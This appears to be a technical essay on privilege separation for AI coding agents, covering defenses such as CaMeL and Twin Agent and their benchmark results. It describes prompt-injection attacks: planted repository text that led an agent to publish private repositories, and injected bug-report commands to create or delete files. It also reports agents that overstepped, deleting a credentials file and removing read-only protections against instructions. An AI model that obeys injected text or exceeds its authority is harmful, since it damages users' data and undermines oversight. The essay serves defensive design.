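# Splitting Broad Agent Tasks into Narrowly Privileged Steps

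## Why split a broad task, and what the argument assumes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can open files, run commands and send requests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the text the model reads and runs the tool calls the model writes, and it can refuse to run them. A refusal takes effect whatever the model's reasoning was, whereas an instruction in the prompt is only text that the model may or may not follow.

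A privilege is permission for an agent or process to read, change or use something, such as a file, command, network address or account. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder stated the rule of least privilege, that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They reasoned that a program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and that there are fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the rule to AI, putting it first among its principles for agents and tying an agent's permissions to its current task.

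Least privilege is less useful when a job is broad. Suppose a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project, contains 400 files. The code records events by calling a function, `log(msg)`, and the team now wants every record to carry a severity level, so every call must become `log(level, msg)`. An agent doing the whole job needs to change all 400 files, so least privilege applied to the job as a whole forbids almost nothing.

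The principle of least privilege rules out a lot of access once a task is split. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a plain program, assigns the parts and collects the results. Each part goes to a worker, an agent that receives a grant, which is a specific set of privileges for that step. Security engineers use the term privilege separation when parts of a system hold different privileges and communicate only through a narrow, defined channel.

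### What one agent holds

The simplest way to make the logging change is to give the whole job to one agent. It gets write access to the repository, a shell for running the tests, network access for downloading the packages the tests need, and a credential for uploading the finished code. There is a good reason for each of these, but the agent usually holds all of them throughout the job. While it edits file 212, it doesn't need write access to the other 399 files, the network connection, or the credential. These are examples of over-privilege, which is privilege beyond what the current step requires. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the same point about agents' reusable skills, arguing that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another, so nobody can judge a permission without knowing the task.

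In practice, the excess often extends well beyond the repository. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes coding agents as inheriting the file, credential and network access of the person who runs them. This reverses the older security default, in which a program starts with no access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. An agent that logs in with an older type of access token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two tools, both read-only.

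### Three ways to harm

Prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. A comment in any one of the 400 files could contain such text. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. An agent that follows injected instructions can do only what its privileges allow, and the harness's settings strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked six coding agents with and without an approval step, using a second model as the approver. Attacks succeeded 29.2 percent of the time with approval and 95.6 percent without it. Human approvers may do worse than that model, since Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that its users approved 93 percent of permission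 requests.

An agent can exceed its authority by mistake, without any attacker involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an agent overeager when it does something the user never authorised while carrying out a harmless task. They built 500 scenarios, each with a way to finish the task within bounds, and planted traps in them, such as a file the agent was not authorised to delete. Their software logged shell commands and internal tool calls, compared the files before and after, and counted a run as overeager if the agent triggered any trap. About 7,500 runs covered 15 pairings of four agent products with six models, and the mean overeager rate was 10.8 percent.

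In one scenario, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, received a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, was the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code deleted all five.

The choice of product made more difference than the choice of model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 percent, while Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 percent. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1 percent in OpenHands and 27.7 percent in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed 74.8 percent of tasks, slightly more than the others, so its low rates did not come from leaving work undone. These results are encouraging for efforts to limit agents from outside the model, though the products differ in more than whether they stop to ask.

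Telling the agent where its authority ends has a less certain effect. In 76 paired scenarios, with Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, the rate was zero when the prompt stated what the user had authorised and 17.1 percent when it did not. Across the full 500 scenarios, where other features of the task also varied, the gap was only about three percentage points.

The headline rate is probably too high. When people re-labelled 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the automatic judge had flagged, which would put the true mean nearer 8 percent if the sample is typical. Every scenario also contains a trap, so the figure does not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026), a second benchmark with 10,000 runs, found overeager behaviour in 19.51 percent of benign tasks, but its method searches for scenarios that bring the behaviour out. Still, both benchmarks show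 that agents overstep even when nobody is attacking them, and often enough to plan for.

An agent might also pursue aims its user did not set. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish overeager models, which are still trying to do what the user wants, from scheming or sabotaging models, which work towards goals that diverge from the user's. Spare privilege is more useful to a scheming or sabotaging model because it has a reason to look for uses of that privilege and to hide them. Splitting may also protect less well against such a model than against accidents, because if 400 workers all run the same model, they may all share the same aim.

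### Counting the exposure

Exposure is how much an agent could damage or leak, and for how long, if it erred or if someone took it over. A crude way to count it is to multiply files by minutes. Suppose each file in the logging example takes one minute. One agent able to write 400 files for 400 minutes has an exposure of

400 × 400 = 160,000 file-minutes.

Now give 400 workers one file each, for one minute each:

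400 × 1 × 1 = 400 file-minutes.

The split cuts total exposure by a factor of 400, whether the workers run in parallel or one after another.

A coarser split reduces exposure nearly as much. If *k* workers split *n* files equally, each holds *n/k* files for *n/k* minutes, and the total is *k* × (*n/k*)² = *n*²/*k*. With 20 workers holding 20 files each, the total is 8,000 file-minutes, 95 percent less than the original exposure. Going from 20 workers to 400 removes most of the remainder, but it adds 380 boundaries where information can get lost.

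A single agent could reach the same 400 file-minutes if the harness opened and closed the files one at a time. But file-minutes don't measure exposure to earlier files. An injected instruction in file 3 is still in the single agent's context when it gets to file 300, while a fresh worker on file 300 never sees it.

The measure leaves out other things that matter more:

- Files differ in importance. A minute of write access to the script that deploys the product is worth more to an attacker than a day of access to a help page.
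- Privileges differ in kind. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar quantity, which they call authority-time, and suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The file count has no entry at all for the shell, the network or the credential.
- Harm does not grow steadily with time. A leak takes seconds, so cutting access to a secret from 400 minutes to one may prevent nothing. Parkinson and colleagues concede this about their own measure, which bounds exposure and not harm.
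- Something has to put the pieces back together. If the program that merges the edits can write to all 400 files for five minutes, it adds 2,000 file-minutes, five times the workers' total. That may be acceptable if it is a short script with no model in it.

So the factor of 400 is best read as an upper limit on how much narrower write access can reduce expected harm in this example. The actual reduction also depends on how likely each worker is to go wrong and what else it has access to.

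### Privilege, context and ability

People often call a worker "small" or "narrow" without saying whether they mean its privilege, its context or its model's ability. Limiting privilege restricts what the worker can do, while limiting context restricts the information the model has when it acts. Ability is separate from both, and a team may choose a weaker model for a worker simply because it costs less.

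What a worker can see, what it is allowed to do, and how capable its model is can vary independently. A worker may be able to read everything and change nothing, as in the read-only planning mode that Barbaste and colleagues found in all four of the coding agents they studied that come from the major model vendors. Another worker may see only one file but hold an administrator's password, and its short instructions don't limit what it can do with that password. A weak model with full access to a production database can delete it by accident, while a very strong model with no network connection cannot send the database anywhere.

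Limiting a worker's privileges overlaps with limiting its context in one way, because reading is itself a privilege. A worker that cannot open a file will not have the contents in its context unless someone passes them along. But leaving a file out of the worker's instructions does not stop the worker from opening it.

### The five premises

The argument for splitting a broad task depends on five premises. Privileges stay broad if premise 1, 2 or 3 fails. If premise 4 or 5 fails, they may well narrow, but the work is done wrong or uses too many resources.

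1. *The job comes apart into steps that each need less than the whole.* The edits in the logging example do: a worker changing one file needs no shell and no network. Finding every call to `log`, on the other hand, takes read access to the entire repository, and running the tests means executing code from all over it. A hunt for a bug that could be anywhere may hardly divide at all.

2. *What a step needs can be known before it runs.* *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the hopeful case. Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could re-issue an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to the difficulty: agents are valuable because they find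 their own way through a task, which tempts developers to supply plenty of tools and credentials at the start. The tidy-up scenario shows how awkward this can get. A grant covering only the two junk files would have saved the credentials, but whoever wrote it would have had to know which two files were junk, and that was the judgement the agent got wrong.

3. *The limits can be enforced and do not add up to wide privilege again.* Enforcement has to sit where the agent cannot undo it. Lim and Neo found that coding agents commonly removed a file's read-only protection when it blocked their task, and one model sometimes went on doing so after the project's written instructions forbade it. Even limits that hold can combine badly. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permissions which look harmless one at a time can form a dangerous chain, for instance when an agent with no access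 to sensitive data has the authority to approve someone else's. In the same way, a worker that can read a secret and a worker that can post to the web amount to a leak if the first can send text to the second. A worker's edit may also run later, as code, with wider privileges than the worker ever had.

4. *A worker can do its step with the little information it receives.* Adding a level to a log call looks mechanical until someone has to choose the level. Whether a failed connection is a warning or an error may depend on whether code in another file tries the connection again. Four hundred workers could each make a sensible choice and still leave the project with logs that nobody can filter.

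5. *The results can be composed at a cost below the benefit.* Somebody, or some program, has to merge 400 edits, run the tests on the combined code and trace each failure to its source. How much of that is worth paying for depends on what the single agent could have damaged. On a disposable copy of the repository, with no secrets and no network, the answer may be very little, and one agent with the run of the place is then the sensible choice. On a developer's own machine, with live credentials in reach, a team can afford a good deal of merging.

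## Privilege separation, from login servers to language-model agents

Dividing a program so that most of it runs without privileges is a much older practice than building language models. The best-known example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over the internet. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman explain how they split it in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), and designs for agents borrow a good deal from their approach.

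### A login server in two parts

A login server takes messages from strangers but needs a lot of privilege. It has to check passwords against a protected database, sign messages with the machine's private key, and open terminals for whichever user logs in. On Unix these operations require the superuser account, which can do anything on the machine. Before privilege separation, a separate process handled each connection and kept superuser privileges until the connection closed. A programming error anywhere in that process, including the code that unpacks data from people who have not logged in yet, could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

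Provos and colleagues replaced this process with two, a monitor and a child. The monitor keeps the superuser's privileges, while the child handles the network traffic. The child has almost no privileges before login. It runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty, read-only directory. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request before acting on it.

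The monitor accepts only requests listed in a fixed table, and the set of valid requests changes as the login proceeds:

1. At the start, the child can make two requests, once each. One asks for numbers used in setting up encryption, which the monitor looks up in a file the child cannot open. The other asks for a signature made with the machine's private key. The monitor returns the signature and keeps the key.
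2. After the encryption is set up, the child can only ask whether a user name is valid.
3. After that, the child can submit a password or another proof of identity. The monitor checks it and replies that it passed or failed.

The monitor shuts down if the child makes a request that is not valid at that point. An attacker who takes over the child before login controls a process that can see no files and can do little through the monitor except try passwords, which the attacker could do anyway.

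The hand-over after login is the hardest part. The child must now run under the user's account, but Unix does not let an unprivileged process switch accounts. So the child packs up its working state, sends it to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which switches to the user's account and unpacks the state. The state includes encryption keys, message counters, unprocessed network data and the compression system's memory. "Exporting state is messy," Provos and colleagues write, and compression gave them particular trouble because each compressed message depends on everything sent before it. Agents have a similar problem, since a worker's half-finished reasoning is lost unless it is moved across a boundary.

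The new child process has all the privileges of the user who logged in, regardless of the task. The design restricts users much less after they log in than before, so it applies least privilege to accounts and not to tasks.

After the split, about 75 percent of OpenSSH's own code ran without special privilege, or 67.7 percent if the libraries it relies on are included. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Login time rose from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds.

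"Preventing Privilege Escalation" estimates that two thirds of future programming errors in OpenSSH would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, assuming that errors are equally likely in every line. That assumption is crude, but OpenSSH's past bugs support the general point. Privilege separation would have contained all five of the security holes that the paper examines in earlier versions. One was in a third-party compression library, where no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The OpenSSH documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

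Provos and colleagues decided by hand where to split the program. In 2004, Brumley and Song tried to automate that decision in *Privtrans*. A programmer marks a few variables or functions as privileged, and the Privtrans tool follows the data through the source code, marks everything that might depend on them, and moves those operations into a monitor. For OpenSSH, the programmer had to add only two marks, one for the private keys and one for authentication. The tool then changed 42 function calls and produced a split comparable to the handmade one. Separation slowed a small web server by 6 percent and `ping`, a network testing program that passes a lot of data across the boundary, by 46 percent.

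Privtrans also keeps privileged objects out of the child process, an approach that reappears in designs for agents. When the monitor opens a privileged network connection, it gives the child only a random number that stands for the connection. The child can include that number in later requests.

Privtrans traces every path that data could take through a program's source code, so it needs a finished program to analyse. An agent normally chooses its steps as it goes, so no program exists before the work starts. A designer must therefore either separate the parts by what they read and what they can do, whatever the task turns out to be, or make the agent write its program first.

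### One model reads, another acts

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and there is no known way to make it reliably follow instructions in one and ignore them in the other. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, therefore proposed drawing the boundary between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes it could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

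Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model writes an instruction to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model writes a reply that includes `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen. If the email contains an injected instruction, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no means of carrying it out.

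`$VAR1` is a stand-in, like the random numbers in Privtrans, but it protects the recipient. The privileged model gets `$VAR1` because the real text is too dangerous for it to read, whereas Privtrans gives its unprivileged child a random number because the real object is too powerful to hand over.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also rules out any task in which the privileged model must decide something based on the text's content. He allowed an exception for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and then safely pass it on.

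The pattern also has a flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to open the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

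### Planning before reading

The DeepMind researchers' system, CaMeL (2025), closes that hole by tracking data. Before anything untrusted comes in, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. In Bob's case, it records that the address came from the notes. A rule attached to the email tool allows sending only to trusted recipients, so if the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

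The program fixes which actions can happen and in what order, while the record limits what data can go into each action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only a fixed plan, in which a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. Text injected into a calendar entry can rewrite the body of that email, although it cannot add a second email to the plan.

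Data tracking takes effort because somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules interrupt users too often, users also learn to approve everything, and the 93 percent approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite suggests that many already do.

The logging example suits a plan of this kind well. Written as a program, the core of the job might look like this:

```
for call in find_calls("log"):
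    level = quarantined_model(
        "How serious is the event recorded here?",
        call.surrounding_code,
        choices=["debug", "info", "warning", "error"])
    insert_level(call, level)
```

Ordinary code finds the calls and makes the edits. The quarantined model reads the code around each call, including any injected comment, and can return only one of four words. At worst, an injected comment can give some log messages the wrong severity. The program contains no shell commands or network requests, so nothing in the repository can trigger one while the program runs.

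Now suppose the job is to find out why one test fails about once in fifty runs. The sensible first step is to run the test many times, and the second step depends on the results. A timeout points to one part of the code and a wrong date to another. Whoever fixes the bug will probably form several theories and drop most of them. A plan written before anybody has seen the error message would have to cover all of these possibilities.

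A planner can try to do that by writing a branch for every outcome it can foresee. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how large such plans become when CaMeL is adapted to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to write the whole program without seeing the screen. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with well-defined tools. Roughly half of each computer-use plan was fallbacks that did not run. At best, the agents kept 57 percent of the performance that frontier models reach on the same desktop tasks without the restriction.

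Attackers can also exploit those branches. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could fool the model that reads the screen, and the plan's routine for dismissing cookie notices would then click on it. They had left out CaMeL's data rules, because a rule can refer to an action like "send an email" but is of little use for a click at a particular point on the screen.

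The evidence against fixed plans is weaker for bug fixing than the argument suggests. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared ways of planning on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

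| Model | Fixed plan | Plan revised after each step | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% |

The fixed plan scored 2.7 to 7 percentage points below the orchestrator with all three models. But it beat step-by-step revision with two of them, so constant replanning does not always help. These plans organised the work but were not a security measure, since the agents had the same actions available under every method. A step such as "find the code that parses dates" also leaves most of the decisions for later. A CaMeL plan has to specify the actual tool calls, which is much harder before anyone has looked at the bug.

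### Letting a little information through

If an agent has to react to untrusted text, some information from that text must reach the part of the agent that acts. Bug reports are a good test because anyone can write one on a public project, and fixing the bug requires knowing what the report says.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. For bug fixing, the quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code, and fills in a form. The form gives the type of bug from a list of about fifty, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each entry in that last list has a file number, a first and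 last line, and a role, such as "suspected to contain the bug".

A planner that has never seen the report uses the form to write three plans for the fix. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, picks the best plan and returns only its number. The privileged agent then works from the form and the chosen plan.

Jacob and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the same benchmark. They added an instruction to each bug report telling the agent to create an unrelated file. The undefended agent solved 68.3 percent of the tasks, and 98.9 percent of the attacks on it succeeded. With the form, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks solved fell to 45.0 percent.

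Two agents with simpler jobs did as well with the same method as without it. One was a shopping agent that received each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10, and the other was a scheduling agent that received proposed meeting times from a fixed list. Reviews and meeting times fit into a few fields without losing much information, but bug reports often don't, because the useful part may be a sentence explaining what the software did and what it should have done.

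The form also took considerable trial and error to design, and it does not prevent false reports. These can still send the privileged agent to the wrong file, or perhaps persuade it to "fix" a security check that was working.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, let free text through but keep it very short. Their notation makes it easy to compare the designs. Let *T* be the trusted material, such as the agent's instructions, and *U* the untrusted material, here the text of the bug report. Let *I*ₜ be the history of what the agent has done and seen up to step *t*. An undefended agent chooses its next action from all three:

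*A*ₜ = π(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ)

Here π stands for the model. Since *U* is one of the inputs, an injected instruction can change the action. Strict separation removes *U* from the input of the privileged agent:

*A*ₜ = π(*T*, ∅, *I*ₜ)

A plan written in advance leaves out the history as well, because there isn't any yet:

*P* = π(*T*, ∅, ∅)

In debugging, the two empty places are where most of the useful information would be.

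Twin Agent uses two agents that are almost copies of each other. The Explore Agent sees everything but cannot carry out privileged actions. The Safe Agent carries them out but cannot see *U*. At each step, the Explore Agent can write a hint *H*ₜ, and the Safe Agent uses it to choose an action:

*H*ₜ = π_explore(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ)

*A*ₜ = π_safe(*T*, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ), where the length of *H*ₜ is at most *b*

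The history *I*ₜ in both lines is the Safe Agent's. The Explore Agent can read this history, so it can omit whatever the Safe Agent already has in its context. Hu and colleagues borrowed this idea from residual coding, a data compression technique that sends only the part of a signal the receiver cannot predict. For example, a bug report may be several paragraphs long, but at a given moment the Safe Agent may be missing only the fact that the crash happens with empty date strings.

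The ideal hint would lead the Safe Agent to do just what an undefended agent would have done with the full report. In symbols, it is the hint *H*ₜ that minimises

*D*( π_safe(*T*, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ), π(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ) )

within the length limit *b*, where *D* measures how far apart two actions are. This is a statement of the goal, and the system does not compute it. In practice, a prompt tells the Explore Agent to send missing facts from the report, or nothing if the Safe Agent can manage without. The software cuts off or blocks hints that are too long, and another model call screens each hint for signs of injection. The Safe Agent's own instructions also warn it not to treat hints as commands.

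Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They injected the reports with instructions to write a code into a file or delete a file. Like Jacob and colleagues, they used GPT-5.2. The two studies used different tasks, so the results in the next table are best compared within each study.

| Study | What the acting agent receives from the bug report | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
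|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, 180 tasks | The full text | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| | A form without free text | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 232 tasks | The full text | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The agent that received nothing solved nothing because it had no way of finding out which bug to fix. This shows that some information has to cross the boundary, but it also makes that agent a weak baseline. The difference between 61.2 and 62.5 percent is only three tasks, so there is little reason to think that hints improve the work. The more important result is that they did not noticeably harm it, whereas the form reduced the successes of Jacob and colleagues' agent by about a third.

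Twin Agent also solved more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters. It solved 62.9 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for CaMeL. The attack rate was 0.1 percent for Twin Agent and zero for CaMeL. Hu and colleagues note that they cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three to save computation, and that CaMeL's own paper reported solving about 35 percent. Twin Agent would still lead that figure by about 28 percentage points.

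The comparison doesn't account for the protection CaMeL provides in exchange for its lower score. CaMeL limits what its interpreter will run, while Twin Agent relies on the observation that strong current models are hard to hijack with a short message that also gets past a detector. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no formal guarantee.

Several of their other results show where the method is weaker:

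- It costs about twice as much per task as the undefended agent, because two models work on every step.
- The AgentDojo average hides a large drop on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the share solved fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent. Gains on travel and banking tasks made up for it in the overall figure.
- Under a stronger attacker, 4.7 percent of attacks on the bug-fixing agent succeeded, or 11 out of 232. When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 tasks five more times each, none of the attacks worked again, so success seems to depend partly on luck. An attacker who can file many bug reports can afford to wait for it.
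- In tests with limits between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent solve more tasks and also let more attacks through. The figures for tasks solved rest on only 20 tasks, so they are too few to show which limit is best.

### How wide to make the channel

The designs differ in how much information an attacker can send to the part that acts. A message that can take *n* different values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among the four severity levels in the logging program carries at most 2.

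One entry in Jacob and colleagues' list of suspicious places carries more information. In a repository of 400 files with about 1,000 lines each, the file number takes about 9 bits, the two line numbers about 10 bits each, and the choice among eight roles 3 bits, for a total of about 32. A hint of 100 characters, each drawn from 95 keyboard characters, can carry up to 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits. The Safe Agent can receive a new hint at every step, so an attacker who controls the Explore Agent could send up to 5,000 characters over 50 steps.

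But the danger of a message also depends on what the receiver does with it, not only on its number of bits. OpenSSH's child can send its monitor a password, which before login is text chosen by a stranger and could be longer than any of Twin Agent's hints. This is safe if the monitor's code has no bugs, because the message type determines how the contents are handled, and the monitor only checks passwords. If the password were an English sentence telling the monitor to hand over the private key, the monitor would compare it with the stored password and reject it.

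A language model may take a sentence as a fact, as advice or as an order, and a command to delete a file easily fits into a hint. Designers can't fix in advance how a model will interpret free text, so they limit how much of it the model receives. The monitor in OpenSSH accepts a short list of request types, which its developers could write down once. With agents, somebody has to choose how much information to let through for each kind of job, and the choice affects both how much work gets done and how many attacks succeed. For the logging example, four words are enough. For bug reports, Jacob and colleagues' form let through too little for the agent to keep its full performance, and 100 characters of text seem to be about enough.

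A narrow channel protects an agent only from text that has to pass through it. In the bug-fixing tests, Hu and colleagues treated the bug report as untrusted and the repository as trusted, and the Safe Agent read the repository's files directly. An injected comment in one of the logging example's 400 files would therefore reach the Safe Agent without passing through a hint. They did treat everything the tools returned as untrusted in their AgentDojo tests, which include the Slack tasks where performance dropped.

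The channel also does not reduce the privileges of the part that acts. OpenSSH's monitor still runs as the superuser after the split, which is tolerable because its code is small enough for people to check closely. The Safe Agent is a language model with a shell and write access to the whole repository. Even with no attacker involved, it can make mistakes that filtering untrusted text would not prevent, as Claude Code did in Qu and colleagues' tidying test.

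## How much privilege a step needs

Narrowing the privileges of the part that acts requires working out what each step needs before it runs. The second premise of the argument for splitting is that this is possible. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives a precise way to state what a step needs.

Let *N* be the operations a step has to carry out, such as reading one file and changing it. Let *A*(*G*) be all the operations that a grant *G* allows. The grant is sufficient if it covers everything the step has to do:

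*N* ⊆ *A*(*G*)

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant on offer allows only part of what it allows. In symbols, there is no grant *H* for which

*N* ⊆ *A*(*H*) ⊊ *A*(*G*)

A minimal grant can still give a step more privilege than it needs, because permission systems offer permissions in fixed sizes. If the smallest available permission covers a folder of 20 files, the minimal grant for changing one of them covers all 20.

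### Five places to cut

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five levels at which a designer can restrict an agent. The table applies them to a worker that has to add severity levels to the `log` calls in `billing.py`, one file in the logging example.

| Level | What the harness limits | The worker on `billing.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the worker can see | A file reader and a file editor, but no shell, browser or upload tool |
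| Calls | Which tool it may use now | Reading first, then editing, then nothing once the edit is in |
| Arguments | What a call may contain | The path must be `billing.py`, and an edit may only insert one of four severity words into a `log` call |
| Data | How much a call returns | Ten lines on either side of each `log` call, with passwords blanked out |
| Delegation | What the worker may pass on | Nothing, since it has no reason to start other workers |

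The limit on arguments provides most of the protection here. Without it, a worker that has only a file editor can still rewrite all 400 files. Many existing permission systems have no such limit. OAuth, the usual way for one program to act on a person's account with another service, grants permission for kinds of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a permission to start bank transfers therefore covers every transfer, regardless of amount or recipient. Network rules can be just as coarse. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test system for coding agents that allows or blocks whole network destinations, so an agent could use a permitted site to look up a published solution to its task.

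In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a tool call's arguments make. For the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, they generated thousands of tool calls, most of them unnecessary. In one task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An instruction injected into the notice calls for the same tool, but with payment 6 and an attacker's account as arguments. A rule based only on the tool's name would have to allow both calls or block both.

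Their measure, which they call leakage, is the share of unneeded calls that a defence would allow, weighted by harm:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls offered)

The weights run from 1, for reading the user's own data, to 27, for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. Leakage was 35.5 percent with a list of the tools each task needs and no limits on their arguments. It was 0.2 percent with a list that also fixed the exact arguments, which Sharma and colleagues wrote from the benchmark's own solutions.

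Nobody has those solutions in advance for real work, and a tight rule can be wrong. Suppose `billing.py` defines `log_payment(msg)`, which calls `log`. Then `log_payment` may need a second parameter, and its callers in other files may have to change too. The rule in the table would block the edit, and no grant limited to `billing.py` would be enough. Somebody has to read the code to identify such files.

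### When there is no single minimum

Even a fully specified step can have several minimal grants. Suppose a worker only has to read `billing.py` and suggest severity levels. The file is in a folder of 20, and the permission system offers two permissions that would do:

- "Read the repository" allows 400 operations, one read for each file.
- "Maintain the billing folder" allows 40 operations, a read and a write for each of the 20 files.

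Suppose a worker can complete a step with either permission to read and change files in one folder or permission to read the whole repository. The definition of least privilege does not determine which to grant, because neither permission contains the other. The folder permission allows a tenth as many operations, but the repository permission does not allow any changes. A team worried about leaks would choose the folder permission, while a team worried about damage would let the worker read the whole repository.

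Xu checked how often this happens in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. The tables cover 23,852 operations in Google's services and 22,305 entries for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace products. Xu built tasks by grouping related operations and worked out every minimal grant for each task. Between 29.8 and 33.3 percent of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of access, had more than one minimal grant, compared with 3.2 percent of the Google tasks. These alternative grants always allow different operations. Since Xu generated the tasks from the tables, the percentages don't show how often agents run into the problem in practice.

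One of the Google cases closely resembles the billing example. To read a project's details in BigQuery, a database service, an agent can hold either a BigQuery permission that allows 286 operations or a general read-only permission that allows 565. By Xu's count, based mainly on the type of web request, 144 of the operations under the BigQuery permission change something, compared with 61 under the read-only one.

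Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't distinguish between competing permissions. In the two main types of access, 67.4 and 74.4 percent of competing pairs had equal ratings. In one pair, both permissions were rated 4, although one reaches 355 operations and the other reaches 11. Vendors could remove the ambiguity by offering a permission that covers only the overlap, which in the billing example would be read access to the folder.

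Choosing permissions step by step could in principle grant more than the whole job needs, but Xu found that this was rare in 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight operations, each within one Google service. Taking the narrowest permission at every step produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8 percent of the time. Xu attributes this to Google's finely divided permissions and did not run the test on Microsoft's.

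### How well models judge what they need

Models are good at rejecting plainly oversized grants when they can choose from a list. Xu gave six frontier models a list of minimal and larger grants, and they chose a minimal one in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions. They were worse at choosing among the minimal grants. In 22.1 percent of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one.

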